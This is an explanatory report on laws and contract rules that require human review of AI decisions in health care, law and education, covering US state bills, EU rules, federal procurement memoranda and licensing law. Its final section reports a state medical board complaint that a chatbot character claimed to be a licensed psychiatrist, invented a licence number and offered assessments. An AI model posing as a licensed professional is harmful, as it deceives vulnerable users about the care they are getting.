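# Requiring human judgement in AI-assisted medicine, law and education through procurement, licensing and liability rules

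## What a human-in-the-loop rule requires

A human-in-the-loop rule is a legal or contractual requirement that a person take part in a decision before an AI system's output takes effect. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites the researcher Ben Green's count of more than forty government policies that call for human oversight of algorithms, and American state legislatures have considered many more since 2025. Supporters expect the person to catch mistakes and answer for the outcome. Critics say the person adds cost and delay, and often approves whatever the machine proposes.

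Suppose a surgeon asks a health insurer to pay for a patient's back operation, and the insurer's AI system recommends refusal. Under pure automation, the refusal letter goes out without anyone judging the case, and the patient may not reach a human being until the appeal. Where the law requires a doctor to decide, a doctor must look at the file before either signing the refusal or approving the operation. Washington State enacted such a rule in 2026, and Texas barred insurers in 2025 from using algorithms to deny care at all, according to Khan's overview of American legislation, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026). Washington's rule, as Khan describes it, covers only refusals, so an insurer can still approve care without involving a doctor. The legislators were evidently more worried about wrongful refusals than about wrongful payments.

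The insurer's doctor is the reviewer, the person a rule requires to check, approve or make the decision. Blanket review sends every refusal to a doctor, while selective review sends only cases that look uncertain or risky, or a random sample. A reviewer can make a mistake by changing a correct AI output, which is called a false override, or by letting a bad output through. The second mistake often results from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor who signs two hundred refusals an hour is rubber-stamping, which means formally complying with the rule without exercising real judgement.

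### In the loop and on the loop

People use "in the loop" loosely, for anything from a mandatory signature to a manager who could in theory step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test. A person is in the loop (a gate, in the paper's shorthand) if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop (a switch) if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override one.

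The easiest way to apply the test is to ask what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If the insurer's doctor must sign each refusal, requests pile up undecided while the doctor is on holiday. If refusals instead go out unless the doctor stops them within 24 hours, they go out unchecked during the holiday. An older engineering scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, and Baum and Laux object that this treats a difference in kind as one of degree. A legislator who replaces an approval requirement with a veto window therefore changes what happens when a reviewer is busy or careless.

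Human-on-the-loop arrangements also differ in when the human acts. A doctor who monitors the system's refusals as they go out can still intervene for a particular patient. A doctor who audits last month's refusals can only change how the system treats later patients. A doctor can also set a rule in advance, such as forbidding the system to refuse emergency surgery, which limits later decisions without the doctor seeing any of them.

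The causal test doesn't depend on the quality of the person's judgement, so a mandatory click counts as a gate however thoughtless it is. Crootof and colleagues also leave quality out of their definition, which is broader and includes people whom others would place "on the loop". They do so because their survey found that the law regularly installs people who have no realistic chance of doing the job.

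### Four kinds of American provision

Khan sorts the American bills and laws by what they require of the person. The simplest require human review. Virginia's HB 1642, a 2025 law, bars AI from any part in critical criminal-justice decisions without "human involvement", a phrase that could cover anything from rereading the full file to nodding approval. Weaker versions only require a company to report whether a person takes part. Others waive the duty to disclose the use of AI once any person has reviewed the text, so a quick glance is enough to avoid disclosure.

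A stronger family of rules gives the worker a right to reject or override the machine. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced in October, would require healthcare employers to let clinicians promptly override an AI output whenever they judge that this suits the patient. Employers could not punish clinicians for doing so, whether by dismissal, a worse schedule or a poor evaluation, and could not share data on how often a named clinician departs from the AI's advice. The bill also covers professionals who decide on coverage for health plans, so it would protect the insurer's doctor in the opening example. It is still in a Senate committee, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's page *Right to Override Act*.

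Khan's next category gives more weight to the person's own evaluation of the case. In August 2026, Khan described California's SB 947, on automated decisions about workers, as requiring reviewers to compile their own evidence. The governor signed the bill on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, but the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, is weaker. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system, a human must corroborate the decision, but may do so with the same data. A reviewer who rereads the same attendance log will tend to reach the same conclusion, so the independence that Khan emphasised has largely gone. One strong provision remains. Once a worker shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on it or that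 it followed the rules. School districts count as employers, so the law covers teachers.

Washington State considered a similar rule for pupils. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5956* (2026) would have barred schools from making an automated system the "sole or determinative basis" of a disciplinary decision, and from suspending a pupil solely on surveillance data "without independent human investigation and consideration of context". The bill passed the state Senate by 35 votes to 13 (Washington State Senate, *Senate Bill Report SSB 5956*, 2026) but died in March 2026 (BillTrack50, *WA SB5956*, 2026).

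Rules in the last category list tasks that AI may not perform. Illinois's SB 3702, a nursing bill, is not law either. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that it went back to the Senate's Assignments committee in May 2026. Khan describes it as barring AI from assessments, care plans, triage and discharge decisions. A parallel House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804*, would bar AI from performing nursing assessments or writing care plans, but would let it take part in triage, admission and discharge decisions if a nurse reviewed and approved them. So even a bill in this strictest category may, for some tasks, require only human review.

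In all four categories, a rule's effect depends heavily on single words. A ban on relying "solely" on AI lets an insurer use software for nearly everything, provided that a doctor contributes something. Requiring the doctor's decision to be "final" ensures that the doctor decides last, but the doctor may have read nothing except the AI's summary. "Meaningful" review is the only one of these terms that refers to the quality of the reviewer's work, but unless the statute specifies how much time, information or authority the reviewer needs, people have to litigate what it means. Washington's "determinative" would have covered a case that "solely" misses, in which a school has other reasons on file but the risk score tipped the decision.

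### Article 22 and Article 14 in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. Most readers take it to require a person in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, reject an output and stop the system.

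Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 can protect people better than Article 22, although it usually does not require anyone to approve individual decisions. A person who approves everything satisfies the wording of Article 22, whereas Article 14 requires someone with the preparation and the power to intervene. (Kaminski, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, has argued elsewhere that Article 22 also implies meaningful involvement, so the contrast may be less stark in practice.) The drafting history fits Baum and Laux's reading. Griesel and Matschak recount in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (2025) that the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI listed several acceptable forms of oversight, only one of which required approval before an output takes effect. The others were review afterwards, live monitoring with a power to stop the system, and limits that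 designers build in from the start.

Article 22 has another weakness, which Crootof and colleagues take from Reuben Binns and Michael Veale. The article applies to the decision with significant effects, which is usually the last step. If software scores a thousand applicants and a person then chooses among the top ten, the automated step that eliminated 990 people may fall outside the rule. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in the *SCHUFA* case, holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

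Article 14 of the AI Act does not bind anyone yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law.

### What a reviewer is for

Lawmakers seldom state what they want the person to do, and Crootof and colleagues find nine different purposes behind the rules. The most obvious is correcting errors. Their example is MIDAS, a fraud-detection program that Michigan's unemployment agency ran in the 2010s. Without human involvement, it flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and began seizing wages and tax refunds when they didn't reply. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed.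 The second rate is still very high, and the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. The state eventually agreed to put a person in every fraud determination.

Correction also covers cases where a generally reliable system is wrong about a particular person. A program that estimates surgical risk may assume that the patient can receive blood transfusions. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them can adjust the estimate.

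Accuracy alone can justify requiring human review only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Researchers call this synergy, and distinguish it from augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone. Augmentation is a good reason to give doctors AI, but it does not justify requiring a doctor where the AI alone would have done better.

The other purposes do not depend on accuracy in the same way. A reviewer can justify a decision, giving the patient reasons to accept or contest. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people found legal decisions less legitimate the more AI took part in them, though the source of the data mattered far more. A reviewer can also take responsibility, so that there is somebody to sue or discipline. This is fair only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to decide. Otherwise the reviewer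 becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system that other people designed and bought. Review can also protect dignity, on the view that a grave decision about someone deserves another person's attention. It can keep people in work, and for that purpose it hardly matters what the reviewer contributes. The remaining purposes are to provide a backup when the system breaks down, to slow it deliberately, to connect it with its users, and to show, by being present, that the government did something. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many current reviewers serve this last purpose.

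These purposes conflict. A reviewer meant to slow the process down will look like a failure in a study of cost, and a legislator concerned with dignity will learn little from a trial that measures accuracy.

### Three levers and three professions

Governments can require human review in three main ways. One is procurement, where a public body makes review a condition of its contracts and payments. For example, it might pay for a scan only if a radiologist has read it. Such a condition binds only those who want public money, but they often make up most of the market.

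Licensing law creates reserved tasks, which only a licensed person may perform, such as representing a client in court. AI can help with these tasks but cannot lawfully take them over, and a professional who signs off on its work without checking it puts their licence at risk.

Liability rules determine who pays when a decision causes harm. This may be the developer, which made the AI system, or the deployer, the organisation or professional that used it. Courts hold professionals to a standard of care, which is the skill and caution they expect of a competent practitioner. Legislators can add a safe harbour, which protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions, such as documenting their review.

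Procurement, licensing and liability rules suit medicine, law and education unusually well. Clients in all three fields have trouble judging the quality of the service. A patient cannot easily tell whether a bad outcome came from a wrong diagnosis or bad luck, a litigant may learn of a missed argument only after losing, and a pupil has nothing to compare the teaching with. Market pressure therefore discourages poor automated services less than it would for, say, translation apps. Most practitioners already hold licences, so regulators know who they are and have a procedure for disciplining them. The state also pays for much of the work, through public health insurance, court-appointed lawyers and public schools.

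Licensing and liability rules are less effective in education. Private tutors mostly need no licence, and American courts have generally refused to hear suits over bad teaching, so a human-in-the-loop requirement there has to rely mainly on public spending.

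## Procurement and payment conditions

A government that pays for a service can make human review a condition of payment. For example, a public hospital buying software that reads chest X-rays can require a radiologist to confirm each report before the patient's doctor sees it. The hospital writes this requirement into the call for bids and then into the contract, so a firm whose product sends out unconfirmed reports must change the product or not bid. After testing the products and choosing one, the hospital checks on it while the contract runs, for instance by comparing when a radiologist opened each image with when the report went out. If reports went out on images that nobody had opened, the hospital can withhold payment, demand a correction or end the contract.

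*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires US federal agencies to follow roughly these steps. First, a team that might include purchasing, privacy and civil-rights staff lists the risks and judges whether the system is likely to weigh heavily in decisions about people. The agency then tests the bidders' systems as far as it can. The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the system on test data that resemble real cases and that the vendor cannot see, so that the vendor cannot tune the product to them.

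A contract condition gets its force from the penalty for breaching it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on the truthfulness and political neutrality of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), tells agencies to label its terms "material to eligibility and payment". This lets them terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The label also matters under the False Claims Act, because a firm that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach of a material condition can owe three times the government's loss. An agency could give a human-review clause the same status, but OMB's instruction covers only the terms on truthfulness and neutrality.

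### The size of the lever

Public money pays for much of American medicine and nearly all of American schooling. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, put health spending in 2023 at $4.9 trillion. Government insurance programmes paid 43% of it, mainly through Medicare, for older and disabled people, and Medicaid, for people on low incomes. Public funds cover 92% of spending on primary and secondary schools and 39% of spending on higher education. The paper does not cover law, which fits its argument less well because private clients buy much of the work.

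The main precedent cited for payment conditions is the HITECH Act of 2009, which paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalised those that did not. About 10% of hospitals had such records at the start, and nearly all did within a decade. Similarly, the federal E-Rate programme has subsidised schools' internet connections since the 1990s, and by 2021, 95% of public-school classrooms had Wi-Fi. Some of this would have happened without the subsidies. It is also easier to check whether a hospital has a records system than whether a doctor thought about a file before signing it. The examples are therefore good evidence that money changes what institutions install, but weaker evidence that it changes how carefully their staff work.

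Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to buy AI that makes workers' skills more valuable, but they do not propose a duty of human review. They think private firms have stronger incentives to automate and so build too little of anything else. Federal and state governments would set goals for how AI should support health workers and teachers, then buy tools that serve those goals. Medicare and Medicaid could pay for care that nurse practitioners and other non-physicians provide with AI support, but only where licensing law allows it. Acemoglu and colleagues also want those laws loosened. Agencies could hold prize competitions instead of writing detailed specifications, to avoid backing the wrong product. Research grants would go to designing AI that people use well, since some pairings do worse than the person or the AI alone.

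The purchasing argument therefore supports human review only indirectly. A hospital could buy a diagnostic aid meant for nurses and let it run unattended at night. The economists favour AI that works alongside a person because they think it is not ready to do most expert work alone but can be a useful assistant even if it makes mistakes. A government that disagreed could spend the same money on automation, and Medicare already pays for one automated eye test.

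### Rules on the government's own AI

A companion memorandum, M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI once they have it. Its strict duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it diagnoses patients, allocates care under public insurance, decides on benefits or estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. Agencies cannot take a system out of this category just by having a human sign off at the end, as they could under a ban on "solely" automated decisions. They can still argue that the output was not a principal basis for the decision.

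Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test the system and write an assessment of its likely effects, which someone outside the development team reviews. It must then train the operators and monitor the results. People adversely affected should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies must also ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but they largely decide what is suitable. OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that would fail in its purpose if it had to wait for approval. M-25-21, like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, therefore allows a human on the loop, who monitors the system without approving each action. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Small pilots are exempt.

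M-25-22 obliges agencies to write these duties into their contracts, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has since drafted a standard clause. GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, covered AI of every kind. It required contractors to provide a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability", including a record of the system's intermediate steps, the reason a request went to a particular model, and links to any sources the system retrieved. It also allowed the government to run its own tests at any time and suspend the system until the contractor fixed a problem.

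Industry objected, and GSA narrowed the clause. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final version applies only where an LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data go directly into it or come out of it. The X-ray reader in the opening example might fall outside the clause entirely. Since the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, contractors have had to supply "commercially reasonable means" of oversight and a summary of the steps the system records, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The buyer can still test the model and suspend its use. But if a system has to be removed, the contractor's liability for the cost is capped at 25% of the order, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

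The clause makes the vendor responsible for supplying a product that a person can oversee, but leaves the agency to find that person, which may be harder. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

The Department of Homeland Security has also changed its rules. It previously required human oversight of any AI it used for significant or final decisions, and now requires it for high-impact uses. Its chief AI officer may waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its list of prohibited uses, if the waiver complies with the law and government-wide policy. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the ban on denying benefits or making arrests based solely on AI output remains, though the officer can presumably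 now waive it.

Public buyers in the EU can use voluntary model contract clauses, which a network of purchasers produced with the European Commission's support and revised in March 2025. One version is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter one is for other systems. The high-risk version turns the Act's requirements, including human oversight, into promises from the supplier to the buyer. The Act's own high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest, but a city that adopts the clauses can have those protections by contract now. Only the city can enforce them, because a resident harmed by the system is not a party to the contract.

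### Paying for a person's reading

Medicare can influence how doctors use AI without buying it, because it decides which services to pay for. It splits the fee for many tests into a technical part, for producing the image, and a professional part, for interpreting it. A physician who reads a hospital patient's X-ray can bill for the interpretation only if a written report goes into the patient's record. A hospital may run AI on the same image, but Medicare does not pay the professional fee for the AI's reading.

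Billing codes can require a human reader or allow payment without one, as the codes for retinal photographs show. Clinics use these photographs to look for eye damage in people with diabetes, and three codes cover essentially the same image. Code 92227 is for review by clinical staff, 92228 is for interpretation by a physician or similarly qualified professional, and 92229, introduced in 2021, is for automatic analysis with nobody reading the image. Regulators had cleared a system for this use in 2018, and the new code gave clinics a standard way to bill for it. Medicare thus pays for fully automated analysis in one narrow test with a well-defined question, while most imaging still needs a human reader for full payment.

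Colorado bars health plans from paying for psychotherapy that an AI delivers. This is less restrictive than a practice rule that forbids AI therapy, because patients can still pay for an app themselves. The ban mainly affects people who can't afford one.

Payment conditions can be enforced through the False Claims Act. A clinic that bills Medicare for a physician's interpretation when no physician looked at the image has made a false claim. In a January 2026 review of health care enforcement published on Mondaq, a law firm said it expects cases over the use of AI in care delivery, medical documentation and billing. Because the clinic bears the risk, it has a reason to keep evidence of who read each image.

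### Who may refuse coverage

State laws on insurers apply when someone decides whether a plan will pay. They bind private insurers whether or not the insurers take public money, so they are not strictly purchasing conditions. Like Medicare's fee rules, though, they use control over payment to keep a clinician in the decision.

California's SB 1120 bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity "in whole or in part", and only a licensed physician or another competent professional may determine medical necessity. Texas's SB 815 bars firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". A law firm's overview that Mondaq (2026) published in August understates both laws. It describes SB 1120 as stopping health plans from judging medical necessity "solely" by AI, and lists Texas among the states that require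 human review. The January article, by contrast, describes SB 815 as a ban on AI refusals.

California still lets insurers use AI during the review if the AI considers the individual patient's records and a clinician makes the decision. Texas permits AI for administrative support and fraud detection. The Texas rule is harder to apply when software recommends refusal and a doctor agrees. On a natural reading, the software has partly made the decision, but an insurer could argue that the software only prepared the file. Texas also lets its insurance commissioner audit the use of these systems at any time, which gives the rule a better chance of working than its wording alone would.

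Maryland, Arizona, Connecticut and Nebraska have passed comparable laws, according to the August overview, and Washington's SB 5395 and Georgia's SB 444 are similar. Most focus on refusals, which gives insurers a modest financial incentive to approve, because refusing requires a clinician's time and approving does not. The incentive weakens as reviews get faster, and it nearly disappears if doctors sign refusals in bulk, as Cigna's reportedly did.

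The state laws have two large gaps. Many big employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, and a federal statute, ERISA, prevents states from regulating those plans as insurance. State laws also generally do not apply to Medicare. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans under contract with Medicare, which requires a physician or other professional with relevant expertise to review a case before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. A December 2025 executive order could open another gap because it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

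The WISeR pilot brings AI into the part of Medicare that the government runs directly. Since January 2026, technology companies in six states have used AI to help screen requests for certain treatments that Medicare suspects are overused, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis and some skin substitutes. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. But the companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves, so the firm that employs the reviewer gains from refusals. Doctors in Texas and Washington, two of the six states, now work under one set of rules for privately insured patients and another for these Medicare patients.

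### Schools, courts and legal aid

M-25-21 applies to the federal executive branch. Its list of high-impact uses includes risk assessments for bail, sentencing and parole, and its definition of high impact covers access to education. A county court or school district that buys the same software has no duties under M-25-21, so it has to write its own conditions. A district that buys an essay-marking system could borrow GSA's language on oversight and add what GSA leaves out, such as a duty on a named teacher to confirm any mark that counts towards a final grade.

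Congress already attaches similar conditions to money for schools and legal aid. Schools that take E-Rate discounts on internet access must filter what pupils can see, and the Supreme Court upheld the same condition for libraries in 2003. Since 1996, Congress has required the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to legal aid organisations, to bar its grantees from bringing class actions, even with money from other sources. Requiring a lawyer to check AI-drafted advice before a client receives it would be less intrusive than either condition, but harder to verify. An auditor can quickly test a web filter or look up a class action in court records.

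### Where purchasing conditions fail

A purchasing condition binds only those who want public money. It therefore strongly constrains hospitals, few of which could survive without Medicare, but not tutoring apps that parents buy. Exemptions for contractors also narrow these conditions. M-25-22 excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by its own choice, and GSA's clause excludes a contractor's back-office systems. If an agency hires a consultancy to assess applications and the consultancy's staff use an LLM without saying so, the agency may never learn of it unless it asked for disclosure, which OMB tells agencies to consider doing.

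Buyers also know less than sellers. Acemoglu and colleagues write that the government currently lacks the expertise it needs to use its leverage, and suggest a central advisory unit that other agencies could consult. Industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A hospital or school district without specialists can copy a model clause, but it will struggle to tell whether the vendor's "means of oversight" would let a reviewer catch an error.

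Inspection is weak even where the rules are clear. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the M-25-21 safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that some had complied, others had reclassified systems or were still finishing the work, and a few seem to have missed the deadline entirely. The rule did lead the Department of Veterans Affairs to fill in the required records for 90 systems, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and to withdraw or retire four others. Homeland Security published its records in July, three months late. Customs and Border Protection, part of that department, had decided that an identity tool for travellers was no longer high-impact. It gave no reason and erased the safeguards it had previously listed,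 according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

Outside auditors have found gaps behind the published lists. The Treasury's inspector general examined five high-impact systems at the Internal Revenue Service. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no record of data-quality tests, though staff said they had done the checks (ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) summarises the audit). Auditors' workload is also growing. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that federal agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, although part of the rise came from fuller reporting. All of these checks concern paperwork, so they can establish that an agency assigned an overseer but provide little evidence of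 whether the overseer ever stopped anything.

People can also fake the evidence. In a 2025 prosecution that the January Mondaq article describes, the defendants allegedly used AI to fabricate recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products, in a scheme that billed about $703 million. Faking a record of human review would be easier, since a clinic would need only a log entry.

The form of payment can encourage too much human review or hurried review. If Medicare pays a fee each time a physician interprets an image, a clinic earns the fee whether or not the physician improves on the AI's reading. Even if the AI became so reliable that a second look rarely changed anything, the clinic would still have a reason to keep the physician reading, and the profession would have a reason to defend the fee. Paying a fixed sum per patient encourages reviewers to hurry. Medicare Advantage plans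 receive such sums and keep much of what they don't spend, so each minute their doctors spend on a file costs them money. Under either arrangement, a buyer who wants careful review has to measure it, for example by slipping test cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

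## Licensing rules that reserve decisions to professionals

Licensing rules, unlike purchasing conditions, bind everyone who does the work. They keep a human in the decision by reserving certain tasks to licence holders, so an AI firm that diagnoses patients on its own account is practising medicine without a licence. They also impose duties on licence holders, who can be disciplined for neglecting them.

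Prosecutors and licensing boards enforce the rules that reserve tasks to professionals. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in the state, so neither software nor a company can qualify, however well it performs. Anyone who practises without a licence risks a fine of up to $10,000 or time in custody, and a board can ask a court to order them to stop. The board itself enforces the duties of licence holders. It investigates complaints and can reprimand a doctor, put them on probation, or suspend or revoke the licence, a loss most professionals would consider worse than a large fine.

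Neither reserving tasks to licensed professionals nor holding those professionals to a standard of care works well alone. If a rule only requires a licensed person to make the decision, a quick signature is enough to comply. The duty to meet the standard of care makes a careless signature risky, but it binds only licence holders, so without reserved tasks a firm could avoid it by employing no licensed professionals.

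Licensing rules can leave doctors a lot of room in how they use AI. California's Medical Practice Act lets a physician use AI, and it does not require the physician to meet patients or talk to them in real time if the standard of care allows remote treatment. Before prescribing, the physician needs an appropriate examination and a medical reason for the drug. A doctor could therefore lawfully work through a queue of AI-drafted treatment plans for people they have never met, as long as a reasonably careful doctor would do the same. The Act does not limit how fast the doctor works, and a medical board usually reviews the doctor's care only after someone complains.

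### California's AB 1979

Governor Newsom signed AB 1979, a California law on AI in health care, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals and other health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices may not use AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves to a licensed person. They also may not use it to direct unlicensed staff through such a function, so a clinic could not have an AI coach its receptionist through assessing a patient's chest pain. Whenever an AI's prediction or recommendation informs a patient's care, the organisation must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment".

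The exemptions cover work that needs no professional judgement, such as sending reminders, telling patients that their records have changed, or helping them find information. Systems for booking, payments or patient education are also exempt from the duty to preserve judgement, provided that the task does not require a licence. A leaflet explaining diabetes would be exempt, but a message telling a patient to change their insulin dose presumably would not. Trainees may use AI in a supervised course of study.

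The March version of the bill barred health organisations from using AI for "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment", according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). By early April the ban covered only AI that would "replace" that judgement, but the California Medical Association still objected that the bill would effectively prohibit AI in patient assessment, care coordination and clinical notes, even where a physician directly supervised the tool, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026) records. The committee replaced the ban with a duty to ensure that no clinical decision rested "solely" on an AI's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output.

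Hospitals were not satisfied, and in May Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, urged legislators on behalf of the California Hospital Association to vote no. By July the bill had its "reasonable steps" wording and no longer included a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The medical association was listed as an opponent in May but is not on the Medical Board of California's August list. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association's position at passage as neutral.

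The change from "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise" matters because a doctor who could overrule the software but never does so has still retained the ability. A hospital would more clearly breach the duty in the final text if its software ordered tests that the doctor could not cancel. The April text required a professional to review and approve decisions based on AI output, which made the professional a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new laws, describes AB 1979 as ensuring that a provider "exercises" independent judgement, which is closer to the April bill than to the one the governor signed.

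The final version is stronger than the April text in one respect, because it bans AI from performing licensed functions independently. In medicine this mostly repeats existing law, but the ban covers every licensed health profession and puts the obligation on the organisation that deploys the AI. Its force depends on what "independently" means, which the section does not define. If a nurse clicks "accept" on two hundred AI assessments in an hour, a hospital could argue that the AI did not act independently.

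Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. She concluded that a human in the loop "is not a panacea". The clinicians were free to reject the model's advice, and a hospital that put its staff in the same position would probably comply with the bill.

The penalties are also vague. A physician who breaks the rules answers to the Medical Board or its osteopathic counterpart, and a licensing board can seek an injunction if the violation amounts to unlicensed practice. The section sets no fine specifically for hospitals, though it preserves regulators' other powers. Board staff expected enforcement to cost little unless the board sought an injunction, which could lead to expensive litigation. That could make a board reluctant to take on a large hospital chain.

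Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for following or rejecting an AI recommendation. He objected that its "solely based on" test was impractical and that the labour commissioner, who would have heard complaints, lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care. A Californian nurse's employer must preserve her ability to disagree with the software, but she lacks the specific protection against retaliation that the bill would have provided.

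### AI and psychotherapy

Illinois adopted a stricter rule for therapy in August 2025. *Public Act 104-0054* (HB 1806) bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administration and background work such as keeping notes, but needs the client's written consent if the AI uses a recorded or transcribed session.

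The Act lets therapists use AI to draft treatment plans and recommendations if they review and approve them. AI may never make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". A therapist therefore could not use software to flag signs of depression in a client's voice, even if they checked every result. After a hearing, the state's professional regulator can fine individuals and companies up to $10,000 per violation.

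The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy. The last exemption may be broad, because someone who talks to a general-purpose chatbot about a bereavement receives much the same words as a therapy app might offer, and the developer can reply that it never offered therapy. The list of licensed professionals also omits physicians, so the limits on how professionals may use AI do not, on their face, bind psychiatrists.

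California's SB 903 would have borrowed much of this structure and allowed more. Under the enrolled text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), AI could make therapeutic decisions, diagnose, detect emotions and screen patients if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. AI conversations with patients needed the same approval unless the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product for that use. The bill also protected therapists from discipline for violations caused solely by a feature they could not control in a tool their employer required them to use. Had it become law, it would have been one of the few rules to address the "moral crumple zone" directly.

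An earlier version of SB 903 passed the state Senate 39–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026). Associations of psychologists, therapists and counsellors backed it, along with a health workers' union. TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, said it would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools when every county in the state is short of behavioural health workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (August 2026).

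Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, the day he signed AB 1979, because he thought its broad definitions would hamper clinical tools not meant to replace therapy. Sheppard's *AI In Psychotherapy* (2026), a law firm's survey, quotes his objection to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". That objection is only partly accurate. The bill would have let AI give a patient a standard questionnaire, score it and send the score to a clinician without prior approval. It would have required approval when the AI used the score to decide how urgent the case was or what care the person needed. Newsom was in effect willing to let software make those decisions without a clinician confirming each one, at least in routine cases. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, plans to reintroduce it in the session that convenes on 7 December.

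Other states fall between these positions. Sheppard reports that Nevada largely limits therapists to using AI for administration, while Colorado and Maine let AI draft treatment plans that a clinician approves. Utah expressly permits mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) lists Tennessee and Colorado among the states that "banned AI therapy chatbots" this year, but Sheppard reads the laws more closely and concludes that both prohibit presenting AI as a therapist and neither bans offering the chatbot.

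### Chatbots that claim a licence

A state can use existing law to act against a chatbot that poses as a doctor. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies, whose platform lets people talk to invented characters. According to the complaint, a character called Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist who had trained at Imperial College London, gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number and offered to do psychiatric assessments. Holland & Knight describes the complaint as the first in which a state medical board has accused an AI chatbot of unauthorised practice.

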